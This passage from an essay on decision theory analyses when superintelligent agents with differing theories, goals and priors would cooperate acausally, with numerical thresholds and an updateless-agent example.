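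This shows that a model can respond to the word "similar" roughly as EDT recommends without checking whether there is any correlation. A superintelligence would presumably check. The models had also learned from human writing, including Hofstadter's argument and the debate over Newcomb's problem, so they may agree because of this shared source rather than because they reached the same answer independently. Alien superintelligences would not have learned from that writing.

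### If agents settle on different theories

If superintelligences end up in separate classes, and each agent's choices are correlated only with those of agents in its own class, each agent will have fewer useful partners, but this may not matter much. In the earlier calculation with a correlation of 1 percentage point, dividing the 10,000 agents that share each goal evenly among four theories raises the necessary benefit only from 1.01 to 1.04 times the cost. In an infinite universe, the necessary benefit would not rise at all.

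The situation is worse if theories and goals go together. Let f be the share of agents with the dominant agent's own goal who also share its theory, and let g be the same share among agents with other goals. Its choice to cooperate is then evidence that its goal loses resources in proportion to f and gains help in proportion to g. In a very large population, cooperation is worthwhile only if

benefit / cost > f / g.

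If 90% of the agents that share an agent's goal also share its decision theory, but only 10% of other agents do, help must be worth more than nine times what it takes to give. If everyone who shares its theory also shares its goal, no benefit is large enough to justify helping. This restates DiGiovanni's objection and adds a possible explanation for why correlations might follow values.

Agents' goals and decision theories might be correlated for several reasons. A civilisation that builds machines of one design and trains them by one method could give them a shared goal and a shared theory. An agent's goal also affects how much it gains from revising its theory. An agent with purely local goals gains nothing from cooperating with distant agents, so it might remain a CDT agent forever. This last correlation would matter little, since such agents would be poor trading partners whichever theory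 they followed.

Agents with different decision theories can still make correlated choices. An EDT agent and an LDT agent deciding whether to help distant civilisations have to answer many of the same questions, such as how common those civilisations are and how few resources it would take to help them. If each would cooperate only when the answers are favourable, their choices will tend to match. But Son-of-CDT declines to help regardless of the answers.

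Agents with the same decision theory can also fail to cooperate if they are updateless and started with different priors. Suppose A and B can each give up 1 unit to provide the other with help worth 10 units. A's prior assigns a 50% probability to B existing, so A values the other's help at 5 units and is willing to trade. B's prior assigns only a 1% probability to A existing, so B values the help at 0.1 units and refuses. A can foresee this, so it keeps its unit too. Even if B later finds overwhelming evidence that agents like A exist, it will still evaluate the trade using its original 1% because it is updateless.
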